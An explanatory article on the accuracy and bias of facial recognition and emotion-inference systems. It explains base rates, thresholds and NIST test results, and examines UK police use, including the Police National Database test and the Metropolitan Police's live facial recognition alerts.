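# Facial recognition and the prediction of emotions, intentions and reactions: accuracy and privacy risks

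## What these systems claim to do and how to read their error rates

Facial recognition software compares faces. A model turns an image of a face into a list of numbers called a template, and the system scores how alike two templates are. Phones use this software to recognise their owners, border gates to check passports, and police to identify people in camera footage. UK police run over 25,000 searches a month on one national database, according to the interior ministry (the Home Office) in its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025).

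Other products are used to infer someone's character, mood or plans from the same footage, or from voices, movements or written records. Success at matching faces does not carry over to these inferences. For example, a border gate could identify every traveller correctly, and the officer would still not know why one of them is sweating.

### Five claims and what would settle them

Most of what suppliers sell in this field comes down to one of five claims.

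| Claim | Everyday example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| This is the same person | A phone unlocks when its owner looks at it | Knowing who held the phone |
| This is person X | Police search a still from a shop camera against custody photographs | A reliable record of who is in the still, and of whether the database holds that person |
| This person has a lasting trait | Software rates a job applicant as conscientious from a video interview | An independent measure of conscientiousness |
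| This person feels Y | A call-centre program marks a caller as angry | The caller's state at that moment |
| This person will do or answer Z | A camera system warns a guard that a customer is about to steal | What the customer would have done if nobody had stepped in |

Verification, or 1:1 matching, checks whether two images show the same person. Identification, or 1:N matching, compares one image against a database of many people.

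The last column of the table gives the ground truth, the facts used to score the system's output. For the two matching claims, a tester can create it by photographing a few thousand volunteers twice and recording their names, so the right answers are known before the test starts. Such lists contain mistakes, but a fingerprint or an identity document will usually settle a dispute.

Some traits are easier to verify than others. An estimate of age can be checked against a birth certificate, but no document records how conscientious someone is, so the tester has to use a proxy, such as a questionnaire or a manager's rating. The software then learns to reproduce the proxy, including its flaws. A criminal record is a similarly flawed measure of criminality because it shows who was convicted and omits offenders who were never caught.

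To check a prediction about someone's feelings, a tester can ask the person, who may not know or may not say, or ask observers to label the face. If observers supply the labels, a perfect score means the software agrees with them about how the face looks, but the person may not have felt that way.

A prediction can only be checked later, and acting on it can prevent the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. If a guard approaches a customer flagged as a likely thief and the customer puts the bottle back, nobody will learn whether the warning was correct. Predicted survey answers are easier to check than predicted thefts. A market researcher who has a language model answer a survey as a certain kind of customer would (a simulated respondent) can ask real customers the same questions. The order of difficulty is therefore only approximate, with intentions among the hardest to check.

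Polygraph research shows how hard it is to test lie detection under realistic conditions. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the research and used 57 studies to estimate accuracy. In the laboratory studies, volunteers typically lied about a mock crime, so the experimenter knew who was lying, but the volunteers had almost nothing at stake. The field studies involved real stakes, but many had no independent way to establish who had lied, and some included cases whose outcome the polygraph examination had itself affected. The report concluded that both kinds of study probably overstate how well the test works in real use.

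The committee also found problems with inferring people's mental states from their bodily responses. Fear of being judged a liar affects the responses that the machine records, and truthful people feel that fear too. In staff screening, where examiners ask questions such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?", employees may not know whether their honest answer is true. The committee saw no sign that any agency had a clear and stable standard for what should count as a "yes".

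### The Home Office's three classes

The Home Office paper asked which technologies a new law on police use should cover. (The government has since confirmed, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), that it intends to legislate.) It sorted them into three classes:

- Biometric technologies match fingerprints, DNA or faces. Voice and iris recognition are newer members of the class.
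- Inferential technologies analyse the body and its movements to infer something about the person, such as emotions or actions. The paper's examples are being untruthful in a polygraph, having collapsed or suffered an injury, and pacing at a suicide hotspot. In its illustration, software runs on live CCTV at a known hotspot and alerts a police station when someone repeatedly paces the area.
- Object recognition matches hats, vehicles or bags. Here the paper imagines police searching hundreds of hours of high-street footage for a jacket of a specific colour and style, to trace the route of someone wanted for a violent offence.

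The biometric class corresponds well to the two matching claims, but the inferential class is much more mixed. An officer can walk over and check whether someone has collapsed. Pacing is visible too, but the police care about it because it may point to suicidal intent, and software could detect every instance of pacing even if most of the people were just waiting for a friend. Lying leaves nothing visible for an officer to check. Good results for a fall detector are therefore no evidence that a lie detector works, even though the two share a legal category. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote in its *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) that emotion-reading systems rest on "highly contested forms of analysis", but it did not make this criticism of matching.

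Object recognition overlaps with identifying people. In the Home Office's example, the police search for a jacket to find the person wearing it. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026), academics who study AI in criminal justice, write in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* that objects are often a proxy for identification. The ICO adds that a search for objects counts as processing personal information if its purpose is to identify particular people or make decisions about them. Oswald and colleagues would regulate by activity and purpose instead of by technology, because a closed list of technologies would need revision almost as soon as it came into force. The three classes already leave out simulated respondents, at the far end of the table above, because these don't analyse bodies, match faces or recognise objects.

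### Counting the errors

A system that flags people can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a person the system flags who does not have the property the operator is looking for. A false negative is a person who has the property but whom the system does not flag. Sensitivity is the share of people with the property whom the system flags, and the rest are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the property whom it flags. Face searches have their own error rates, the false positive and false negative identification rates (FPIR and FNIR).

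Most systems produce a score, and someone chooses a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a flag. A lower threshold misses fewer of the people sought but wrongly flags more other people. A higher one does the reverse, so reducing both errors at once requires a better system.

Neither rate tells an officer what to make of the flagged person standing in front of them. For that the officer needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have the property. It depends on the two rates and also on the base rate, which is how common the property is among the people examined:

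positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line of the formula is the share of everyone examined whom the system flags correctly, and the bottom line is the share it flags at all. The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability with new evidence.

Suppose a city scans a million people, of whom 10 are offenders, with a detector that catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It catches 9 of the offenders and wrongly flags about 10,000 other people. So 9 of roughly 10,009 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 0.09%.

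This detector gives the correct verdict on 99% of the people it scans, but a device that never flagged anyone would be correct on 99.999%. Overall accuracy is almost useless as a measure when the target is rare, because nearly all the correct verdicts are for innocent people.

Even large improvements to the detector can leave most of its flags wrong, though reducing false positives helps more than raising sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases the positive predictive value only to 0.1%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, increases it to about 0.9%. For even half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only 9 of the 999,990 innocent people. Examining a group with a higher share of guilty people helps far more. Among 1,000 suspects of whom half are guilty, the original detector flags 450 guilty people and 5 innocent ones, so 99% of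 its flags are right.

The National Research Council's polygraph committee reached the same result. It imagined giving 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, a test somewhat more accurate than it thought the polygraph could be. If the threshold is low enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If the threshold is raised so that only 39 loyal employees fail, the test classifies over 99.5% of people correctly, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. In a separate calculation, the committee applied the same test to two groups. Among criminal suspects with an even chance of guilt, 81% of those who failed would be lying. In a workforce where one person in 1,000 was lying, only 0.4% of those who failed would be. The committee found that the base rate had by far the most influence on the ratio of false alarms to correct ones, and said that its conclusions held for any diagnostic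 procedure of similar accuracy.

A supplier may reply that a flag only starts an inquiry, and that can be a good answer. If a second check on the 10,009 flagged people had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 8 offenders and 100 innocent people. Medicine screens for uncommon diseases in this way, with a more accurate follow-up test for those who screen positive. The National Research Council noted that the polygraph has no such follow-up test. A face match usually can be checked, because the person has documents and fingerprints. A flag for anger or bad intent, like a polygraph result, has no such check. The lack of ground truth makes it hard for researchers to measure the system's accuracy and for an officer to verify a flag.

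Research papers often also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the system gives a higher score to a random person who has the property than to a random person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing two systems on the same data because it does not depend on the threshold. But an AUC of 0.90 does not mean that 90% of flags are right. The committee's imaginary spy test had an AUC of 0.90, and at the lower threshold more than 99% of the people who failed it were loyal.

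### Questions to ask of any accuracy figure

- Accuracy at what? The 57 polygraph studies all concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, while the agencies wanted to screen staff for spies. The committee refused to carry the results across. In the same way, a figure for detecting pacing says nothing yet about detecting suicidal intent.

- Against which truth? Someone decided what the right answers were. A buyer should find out who, by what method, and whether they had already seen the system's output.

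- On whom? Researchers often test on groups in which half the people have the property, which is efficient but artificial. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, a statistical guide for eye research, warns against reading a positive predictive value directly off such a study; the remedy is to take the two error rates from the study and put a realistic base rate into the formula. Even the error rates may shift with the population. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can show the responses that examiners expect of liars. It also worried about people who train to beat the test, and real spies have more reason to do that than volunteers in a laboratory.

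- At which threshold? Oswald and colleagues point out that companies put their similarity scores on different scales, so a score of 0.8 has no meaning until someone shows how often matches at that score turn out to be wrong in the setting where the police will use it. They add that choosing a threshold is a value judgement about which errors to tolerate. A buyer needs both error rates at the one setting that the operator will use. A sensitivity from one threshold printed beside a false positive rate from another describes a system that nobody can run.

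- As a share of what? In the million-person example the same 10,000 mistakes amount to 1% of the people scanned and 99.9% of the flags, and a brochure could print either number truthfully. The base rate needed to get from one to the other is never known exactly in screening, according to the National Research Council, but rough bounds will do. The committee's own preferred figure was the number of false alarms for each correct one, and for the city's detector that is about 1,100.

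## Running a face search and testing its accuracy

The claim that software can match faces is the easiest of the five to test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run public tests of face searches since 2002, and the recent ones use millions of photographs. The best software now finds a person from a clear portrait almost every time. How close a particular use comes to that accuracy depends on how the search works and on its operator's choices.

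### From a photograph to a template

A search has five steps:

1. The software finds the face in the photograph.
2. It rotates, scales and crops the image so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions.
3. A neural network turns the aligned image into a template.
4. The software compares this template with the templates in the database and gives each pair a similarity score.
5. It returns either everyone who scores above a threshold or a ranked list of the highest scorers.

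Developers train the network on photographs labelled by person. Training repeatedly adjusts the network so that templates from photographs of the same person lie close together and those from photographs of different people lie far apart. The network should then do the same for people outside the training set, even when the lighting differs or the photographs were taken some years apart. Developers don't specify which features the network measures, and the individual numbers in a template usually have no identifiable meaning.

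*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, a NIST test report (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018), states that early researchers trained their algorithms on many images of about 10,000 people, and later researchers on images of about 10 million. Companies keep their training photographs secret. Their templates also differ in size, from under 100 bytes to over four kilobytes (NIST, 2019). One company's templates do not work with another company's software, so an agency that changes supplier has to recompute all its templates from the stored photographs.

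### Comparing two templates

A common way to score two templates, a and b, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line is the sum of each number in a multiplied by the number in the same position in b. The length of a, written |a|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 if the two templates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

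Real templates typically hold hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the database holds (1, 2, 2) for Anna. A new photograph of Anna gives (2, 2, 1), and a photograph of a stranger gives (2, −1, 2). All three templates have a vector length of 3. Anna's new photograph scores (2 + 4 + 2) / 9 = 0.89 against the stored template, and the stranger's scores (2 − 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.44. With a threshold of 0.6, the system matches Anna's new photograph and rejects the stranger's, but with a threshold of 0.4 it matches both to Anna.

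*Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), shows how much scoring scales can differ between companies. Four algorithms compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia scored the pair 6,803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored it 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave a higher number than Paravision's, 0.562, but one in 500 pairs of different people would reach that score, and Grother counts it as a failed match.

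### Threshold or ranked list

Verification needs only one comparison. Its accuracy is measured by two error rates. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that score below it. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives a recent example from border photographs. At an FMR of one in a million, a mid-ranked algorithm had a false non-match rate of 0.0108, so it rejected about one in 93 pairs of photographs of the same person.

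Identification has its own two error rates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are *not* in the database that return someone. The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is the share of searches for people who *are* in the database that fail to return them.

Operators set up these searches in different ways. A gym that admits members by face sets a high threshold and expects one name. A border post looking for deportees also sets a high threshold but expects no name for most travellers. Detectives with a still from a crime scene often set no threshold. They ask for a fixed number of candidates, say 50, and look through all of them.

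A search without a threshold returns candidates even when the person in the photograph is not in the database. Detectives who request 50 candidates would then get 50 names, all of them wrong. NIST therefore puts the false positive identification rate (FPIR) of such a search at 100%.

A threshold removes most of those false leads, but it also hides some correct ones. Grother and colleagues tested a Microsoft algorithm with and without a threshold on a database of 12 million people, with one mugshot each. When they accepted the top candidate whatever the score, the algorithm missed the right person in 0.45% of searches for people in the database. When they set the threshold so that only one in 1,000 searches for people not in the database returned anyone, it missed 15.8%. In many of the additional misses, the right person still ranked first but scored below the threshold.

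If police use that software to search for 1,000 people, 500 of whom are in the database, a search without a threshold misses about 2 of those 500. For each of the other 500 people, it puts an innocent person at the top of the list. With the threshold, police miss 79 and probably get no innocent people. Searching without a threshold suits a murder inquiry with one photograph and a team to check the candidates. The threshold works better for a camera that scans thousands of passers-by, because nobody could check a list for each of them.

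In the procedure that Grother describes for Clearview AI, a company whose software searches faces gathered from the internet, the investigator first searches with a high threshold and can lower it and try again if nothing comes up. Each time the investigator lowers the threshold, a match is more likely to be the wrong person, so investigators should record the threshold at which the match appeared.

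A search that returns no match does not rule anyone out. A low score can come from two different faces or from a bad photograph of the right person, and NIST says that face recognition algorithms are not built to exclude people.

### More stored faces, more chances of a false match

Each extra person in the database is another chance for a stranger to match by accident. If N is the number of people stored, then:

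FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

The term in brackets is the chance that one comparison produces no false match. Raising it to the power N gives the chance that N comparisons produce none, if the comparisons are independent. As long as N × FMR is much smaller than 1, the FPIR is close to N × FMR, so a database ten times as large gives about ten times as many false positives.

Grother gives the example of a casino that compares its visitors with 500 known cheats. With an FMR of one in a million, the FPIR is one in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the system wrongly flags about five of them. In the next table, only the size of the database changes. The FMR is still one in a million, and there are still 10,000 visitors, none of whom is in the database.

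| People in the database | FPIR | Visitors wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 1 million | 63% | 6,300 |
| 12 million | over 99.99% | almost all 10,000 |

One false match in a million comparisons is low enough for unlocking a phone but too high for searching a national database. An operator searching a database of 12 million people would need an FMR of about one in 12 billion to bring the FPIR down to one in 1,000. Operators usually do this by raising the threshold, which causes more misses. Grother and colleagues found that an algorithm from the Chinese company Yitu missed 1.6% of people in a database of 1.6 million and 12.4% in one of 12 million, with an FPIR of one in 1,000 both times. The two tests used different sets of photographs, so database size may not explain the whole difference.

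Searching a shorter list is often simpler. For instance, an airline can compare passengers at the gate with only the travellers expected on that flight, which NIST has studied with US border officials. With 300 people on the list and a false match rate of one in a million, someone who isn't on the list would match a person who is about once in 3,300 searches.

The formula assumes one FMR for everybody, but the rate varies between demographic groups and is much higher for close relatives. Grother also reports that, contrary to the formula, some algorithms have an FPIR that stays roughly constant as the database grows. A buyer should ask for results from a database about as large as the one they will search.

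### How NIST tests the software

NIST calls its programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Older reports refer to the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), which NIST has since split in two. A separate evaluation now covers image analysis, including estimating age and detecting doctored photographs.

Any developer in the world can enter NIST's test free of charge. The developer sends a compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing how it works. NIST does not train or adjust it. Nearly all the photographs have never been available to developers, so they cannot tune their software to the answers. The main set in 2018 held 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. NIST fills a database from this set, then searches it with new photographs of people in the database to measure how often the software misses someone, and with photographs of people outside it to measure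 how often the software returns the wrong person.

This test is much better than a supplier's own demonstration, but it does not certify products. The entries are prototypes from research laboratories, and a police force may be using something older. Accuracy also varies greatly between suppliers. In 2018, Grother and colleagues found miss rates ranging from a few tenths of one percent to over 50% in the same scenario. No single accuracy figure therefore applies to all facial recognition, and a buyer needs the results for the exact version on offer.

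### What the best systems score

The largest gains in accuracy came between 2013 and 2018, when developers replaced older methods with deep convolutional neural networks, a type of network suited to images. Each figure below is for one of the leading algorithms, searching mugshots against other mugshots.

| Algorithms from | People in the database | Setting | Miss rate (FNIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.6 million | Top candidate, any score | 4.1% |
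| 2018 | 1.6 million | Top candidate, any score | 0.23% |
| 2013 | 1.6 million | FPIR of 0.001 | 9.7% |
| 2018 | 1.6 million | FPIR of 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 2018 | 12 million | Top candidate, all past photographs stored | 0.19% |
| 2018 | 12 million | Top candidate, latest photograph only | 0.45% |
| 2018 | 12 million | FPIR of 0.001, one photograph each | 10.7% |

The figure people quoted from this test, a miss rate below 0.2% among 12 million people, is correct but applies to a search with no threshold and with every past photograph of each person on file. In the same report, NIST warned that for at least 10% of images the software often ranked the right person first but with a score no better than strangers get, so a human had to decide. In its next report, on algorithms submitted later in 2018, NIST found miss rates approaching 0.1% and said that at least 5% of images still needed human judgement.

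At error rates this low, mistakes in the test data affect the results. The lowest miss rate in the 2019 report was 0.038%, or 58 misses in 154,549 searches. NIST examined the remaining misses and found people who had aged or had facial injuries, but also clerical errors, pictures of objects and a second face printed on a T-shirt. Cleaning up such images later reduced the miss rates of all the algorithms (NIST, 2021), so part of the apparent progress since 2019 came from better data. Data errors also affect false positives. According to Grother, some of the highest scores between supposed strangers come from photos of the same person, whom the police have on file under two identities.

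The results reported since then are good but harder to interpret. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported in 2023 that Idemia had correctly matched 99.88% "of 12 million faces", but 12 million is the size of the database, and NIST runs far fewer searches. In July 2024, ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* gave miss rates of 0.15% for NEC and 0.10% for SenseTime, both at an FPIR of 0.001. If those were mugshot searches among 12 million people, the miss rate at that setting had fallen about a hundredfold since 2018. With a smaller database, the improvement would be smaller. The article also said that NEC's systems identified people correctly 99.85% of the time, which is true only of people in the database.

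In the newest claim, made in August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm ranked first in NIST's mugshot tests, including the one with 12 million people. The press release gives no miss rate or FPIR, so the ranking shows only that the algorithm did better than the other entrants. The company also reports that errors on visa and border photographs fell by more than 40% compared with its 2025 entry, but without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether that reduction is one traveller in 100 or one in 10,000.

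A buyer can settle such questions in NIST's results, which it updates as new algorithms arrive. The miss rate has to come from the same row as the FPIR, the database size and the type of image. NIST often prints rates as proportions, so 0.001 means 0.1%, and an article that copies it as "0.001 percent" understates the miss rate a hundredfold. This error is easy to check for. In the 2019 set of 154,549 searches, a miss rate of 0.001% would mean one or two misses, but the best algorithm had 58.

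### What the headline figure leaves out

Grother says in his slides that a face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. An investigator with a photograph of an unknown suspect cannot be sure that the suspect is in the database, and often cannot be sure that the stored photograph is recent enough or that nobody has manipulated the image. NIST studies several of these problems separately, but a miss rate for good portraits does not reflect them.

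Image quality is the most familiar problem. In an ideal portrait, the light is even, nothing covers the face, and the head is turned no more than about five degrees to either side. Leading algorithms can now match much worse images, though they still fail on some. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They found him, with high scores, from a 2014 photograph in full profile and from others in shadow or with his head tilted. But a search with one difficult photograph did not return him among the first 50 candidates, and only one algorithm found him from another, in 15th place. This demonstration used only one man's pictures, so it does not provide an error rate.

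A border gate can photograph a traveller again if the first image is poor, but police cannot retake a frame from a shop's CCTV. Poor images cause false matches as well as misses. Grother gives an example of a face only 32 by 24 pixels that scored highly against a different person, and false matches also become more common as the head turns away from the camera. An operator who keeps the threshold that worked for portraits may therefore get more false matches from CCTV than the portrait test suggested. It is safer to reject the worst images before the search.

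Ageing reduces accuracy most for people first photographed when they were young. In one NIST test with a database of 1.6 million travellers, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI searched for people whose stored photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. It missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Accuracy was highest for people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60. Some other companies' algorithms did much better. A police force that keeps custody photographs of 13-year-olds for a decade should expect to miss many more of them than of the other people in its database.

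Twins are a harder problem because a better camera does not help. By Grother's figures, about 0.7% of people in the US are identical twins, so a database of 12 million Americans could include about 84,000 of them. Apple says the chance that a random person can unlock one of its phones is about one in a million, but warns that the risk is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13.

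The most widely quoted tests also use genuine photographs of people who are not trying to fool the system. One known attack uses a morph, an image that blends two people's faces so that it resembles both. In countries where applicants supply their own passport photographs, an accomplice can submit a morph and receive a real passport, which the other person then uses to travel. Software can look for traces of the blending, but it tends to work only on morphs from generators it was trained on. Detection is more dependable at the border, where the system can compare the passport picture with a live photograph of the traveller. Image generators can also produce portraits of people who do not exist. A search for such a face has no correct match, so every person on a ranked list of results would be a wrong match.

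Finally, NIST's test does not cover the people who review the results. When the software returns a ranked list, it always includes candidates, so the reviewers are the only protection for someone who is not in the photograph. Their task is harder than comparing two random faces because the search has picked out the most similar strangers among millions. Grother cites a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues that compared forensic face examiners, people with an unusual gift for faces and several algorithms. The two human groups did about equally well, but individual accuracy varied widely within each group. According to Grother, people do worse than software on strangers' faces, especially when tired, rushed or untrained. They can do better with people they know well, with twins, and when a small feature visible in only one photograph shows that the two people are different. NIST advises agencies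 to keep high-resolution photographs from several angles for these comparisons, since a side view can show the ear.

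## Checking whether errors fall more heavily on some groups

The false match rate (FMR) is an average over everyone in the test, and the rate for particular groups can be much higher or lower. Grother breaks the rate down by country of birth for men aged 20 to 35, using a recent algorithm from the company Innovatrics and the same threshold for every country. The algorithm wrongly matched two different Polish-born men about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two different Ghanaian-born men about once in 1,550.

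Such software can still look very accurate on average. Suppose it compares a million pairs of different Polish-born men and 100,000 pairs of different Ghanaian-born men. It wrongly matches about 42 of the Polish pairs and 65 of the Ghanaian pairs. It is right 99.99% of the time, but about three in five of its false matches involve Ghanaian-born men, who make up only one in 11 of the comparisons.

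### Why the rates differ

If few of the training photographs show people from a certain group, the neural network can produce templates that are too similar for different members of that group. Pairs of strangers from that group then get higher similarity scores than pairs of strangers from other groups.

The operator still applies one threshold to everyone because, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains, a system usually can't adjust it to the person in the photograph. More pairs of strangers from the high-scoring group therefore score above the threshold and are wrongly matched. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that this happens even with excellent photographs, so a better camera won't fix it.

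Missed matches depend much more on the photograph. Too little light hides detail in dark skin, and too much washes out fair skin. A camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. Better lighting and an adjustable camera help reduce these errors.

One group can have more false positives and fewer misses than another at the same threshold when its similarity scores run higher both for photos of the same person and for photos of different people. The system is then better at finding members of that group who are on a police list, but also more likely to flag those who aren't. A buyer who sees only one of the two error rates could easily misjudge which group is worse off.

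### Gender Shades and NIST's tests

The best-known figure on this subject comes from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The magazine Policing Insight mentions the study among tests of facial recognition, with error rates 40 times higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. These rates shouldn't be quoted as rates of misidentification, because the software doesn't compare one face with another and so cannot produce a false match. The study was still a good reason to test face matching by group.

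NIST published such a test the following year, using 18.27 million photographs. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reported that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates differed far less. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reported that in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, African American women had more false positives, though not with every algorithm. The algorithms with the most equal rates were also among the most accurate, so a buyer did not have to give up accuracy to get more equal treatment.

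Those results describe software at least seven years old. For its current tests, NIST fills a database with border photographs of about 350,000 adults from four regions and searches it with good-quality portraits. In one of three examples NIST highlights, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times the European rate, and in the third the difference was no more than threefold. Gaps remain, but their size still depends heavily on which algorithm the operator buys.

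These ratios partly reflect who is in the database. It holds 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman is compared with over three times as many strangers from her own group as an Eastern European woman is. If nearly all false matches occur within a group, the difference in group size accounts for a factor of about 3.4, and the algorithm accounts for the remaining factor of about 60. The database holds only 10,675 West African women, so the same rough correction raises their ratio from 19 to about 50. For this reason, NIST warns that its ratios do not carry over to other databases.

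### The test of the Police National Database

UK police search custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face from a crime scene or a video, using software from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office, which released the results in December 2025 as *Facial Recognition Technologies*.

The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of women and men. The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914, in which any result above the threshold was false.

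Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, and results barely differed between groups. Differences appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The next table shows, for this and other thresholds, how many of every 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would return a false result.

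| Threshold | Right person returned | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 4 | 400 | 550 | 990 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 240 | 1,860 | 2,370 | 3,850 | 620 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 1,160 | 4,370 | 5,100 | 7,160 | 2,680 |

At 0.8, the figures for Black women and Black men differ greatly, which the test would not have shown if it had reported results only by ethnicity.

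The gap between white and Black subjects is too large to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and their rate of 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. For white subjects, the standard error is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if every false result came from one volunteer. Ratios such as "100 times more often" are therefore unreliable.

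The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, has a different mix of people and receives worse photographs, so police should expect more false results at any given threshold than the table shows. A setting that produced no false results in 3,914 test searches may still produce some in real use.

A false result directly harms someone in the database, whom the police may treat as a suspect, rather than the person in the crime-scene photograph. The two usually belong to the same group, so which groups are harmed also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results as if the searches followed the ethnic mix of recorded arrests, about 10% of which were of Black people. Black people made up 14% of the people wrongly placed at the top of the list without a threshold, and 25% with a threshold of 0.7.

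With the threshold, only 13% of these searches returned anyone. Per 1,000 searches, the number of Black people wrongly placed first fell from about 140 to about 33, and the number of white people fell even more, from about 630 to about 56. A threshold can therefore make the errors less equal and still prevent most of them in every group. Anyone judging a system should ask for the number of people affected as well as each group's share.

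### The police forces' objection to a higher threshold

Police chiefs had known about the problem for over a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the events from internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The chiefs received an earlier review by the laboratory in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, and this greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

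The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". Losing those matches did real harm if many were correct. But a search that returns only a stranger also counts as producing a potential match, so the fall includes false leads that the police were better off without. To judge whether the higher threshold was worthwhile, the council would have needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost about seven correct matches in 100. The loss is probably greater with blurred stills from shop cameras.

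The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm in which independent testers had found no statistically significant bias. It planned to test the algorithm in early 2026 and expected to start using it that year. It also said that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. The laboratory did not measure how many false matches this review catches. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a wrong match. The Home Office and the council would not say which threshold was in use.

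The regulator, the ICO, did not know about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### Eight out of ten false alerts

Live facial recognition compares passers-by on video with a watchlist of faces the police are looking for. London's Metropolitan Police scanned over three million faces this way in the year to September 2025. The system wrongly flagged ten people, eight of whom were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said the sample was very small and any imbalance was "not statistically significant".

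By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. To check the force's claim, one needs to know what share of the people scanned were Black. If that share is p, and every person scanned is equally likely to cause a false alert, then:

chance of 8 or more out of 10 = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The three terms are the chances that exactly eight, nine or ten of the ten people are Black. The 45 and the 10 are the numbers of ways to choose which eight or which nine.

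| Share of people scanned who were Black | Chance of 8 or more out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.008% |
| 30% | 0.16% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 17% |

The force's claim therefore holds if about half or more of the people it scanned were Black. With a test that counts imbalances in either direction, about 45% would be enough. If the share was 40% or lower, the imbalance was significant. The statement quoted by the BBC does not give this share or any other basis for the comparison, so readers cannot check the claim.

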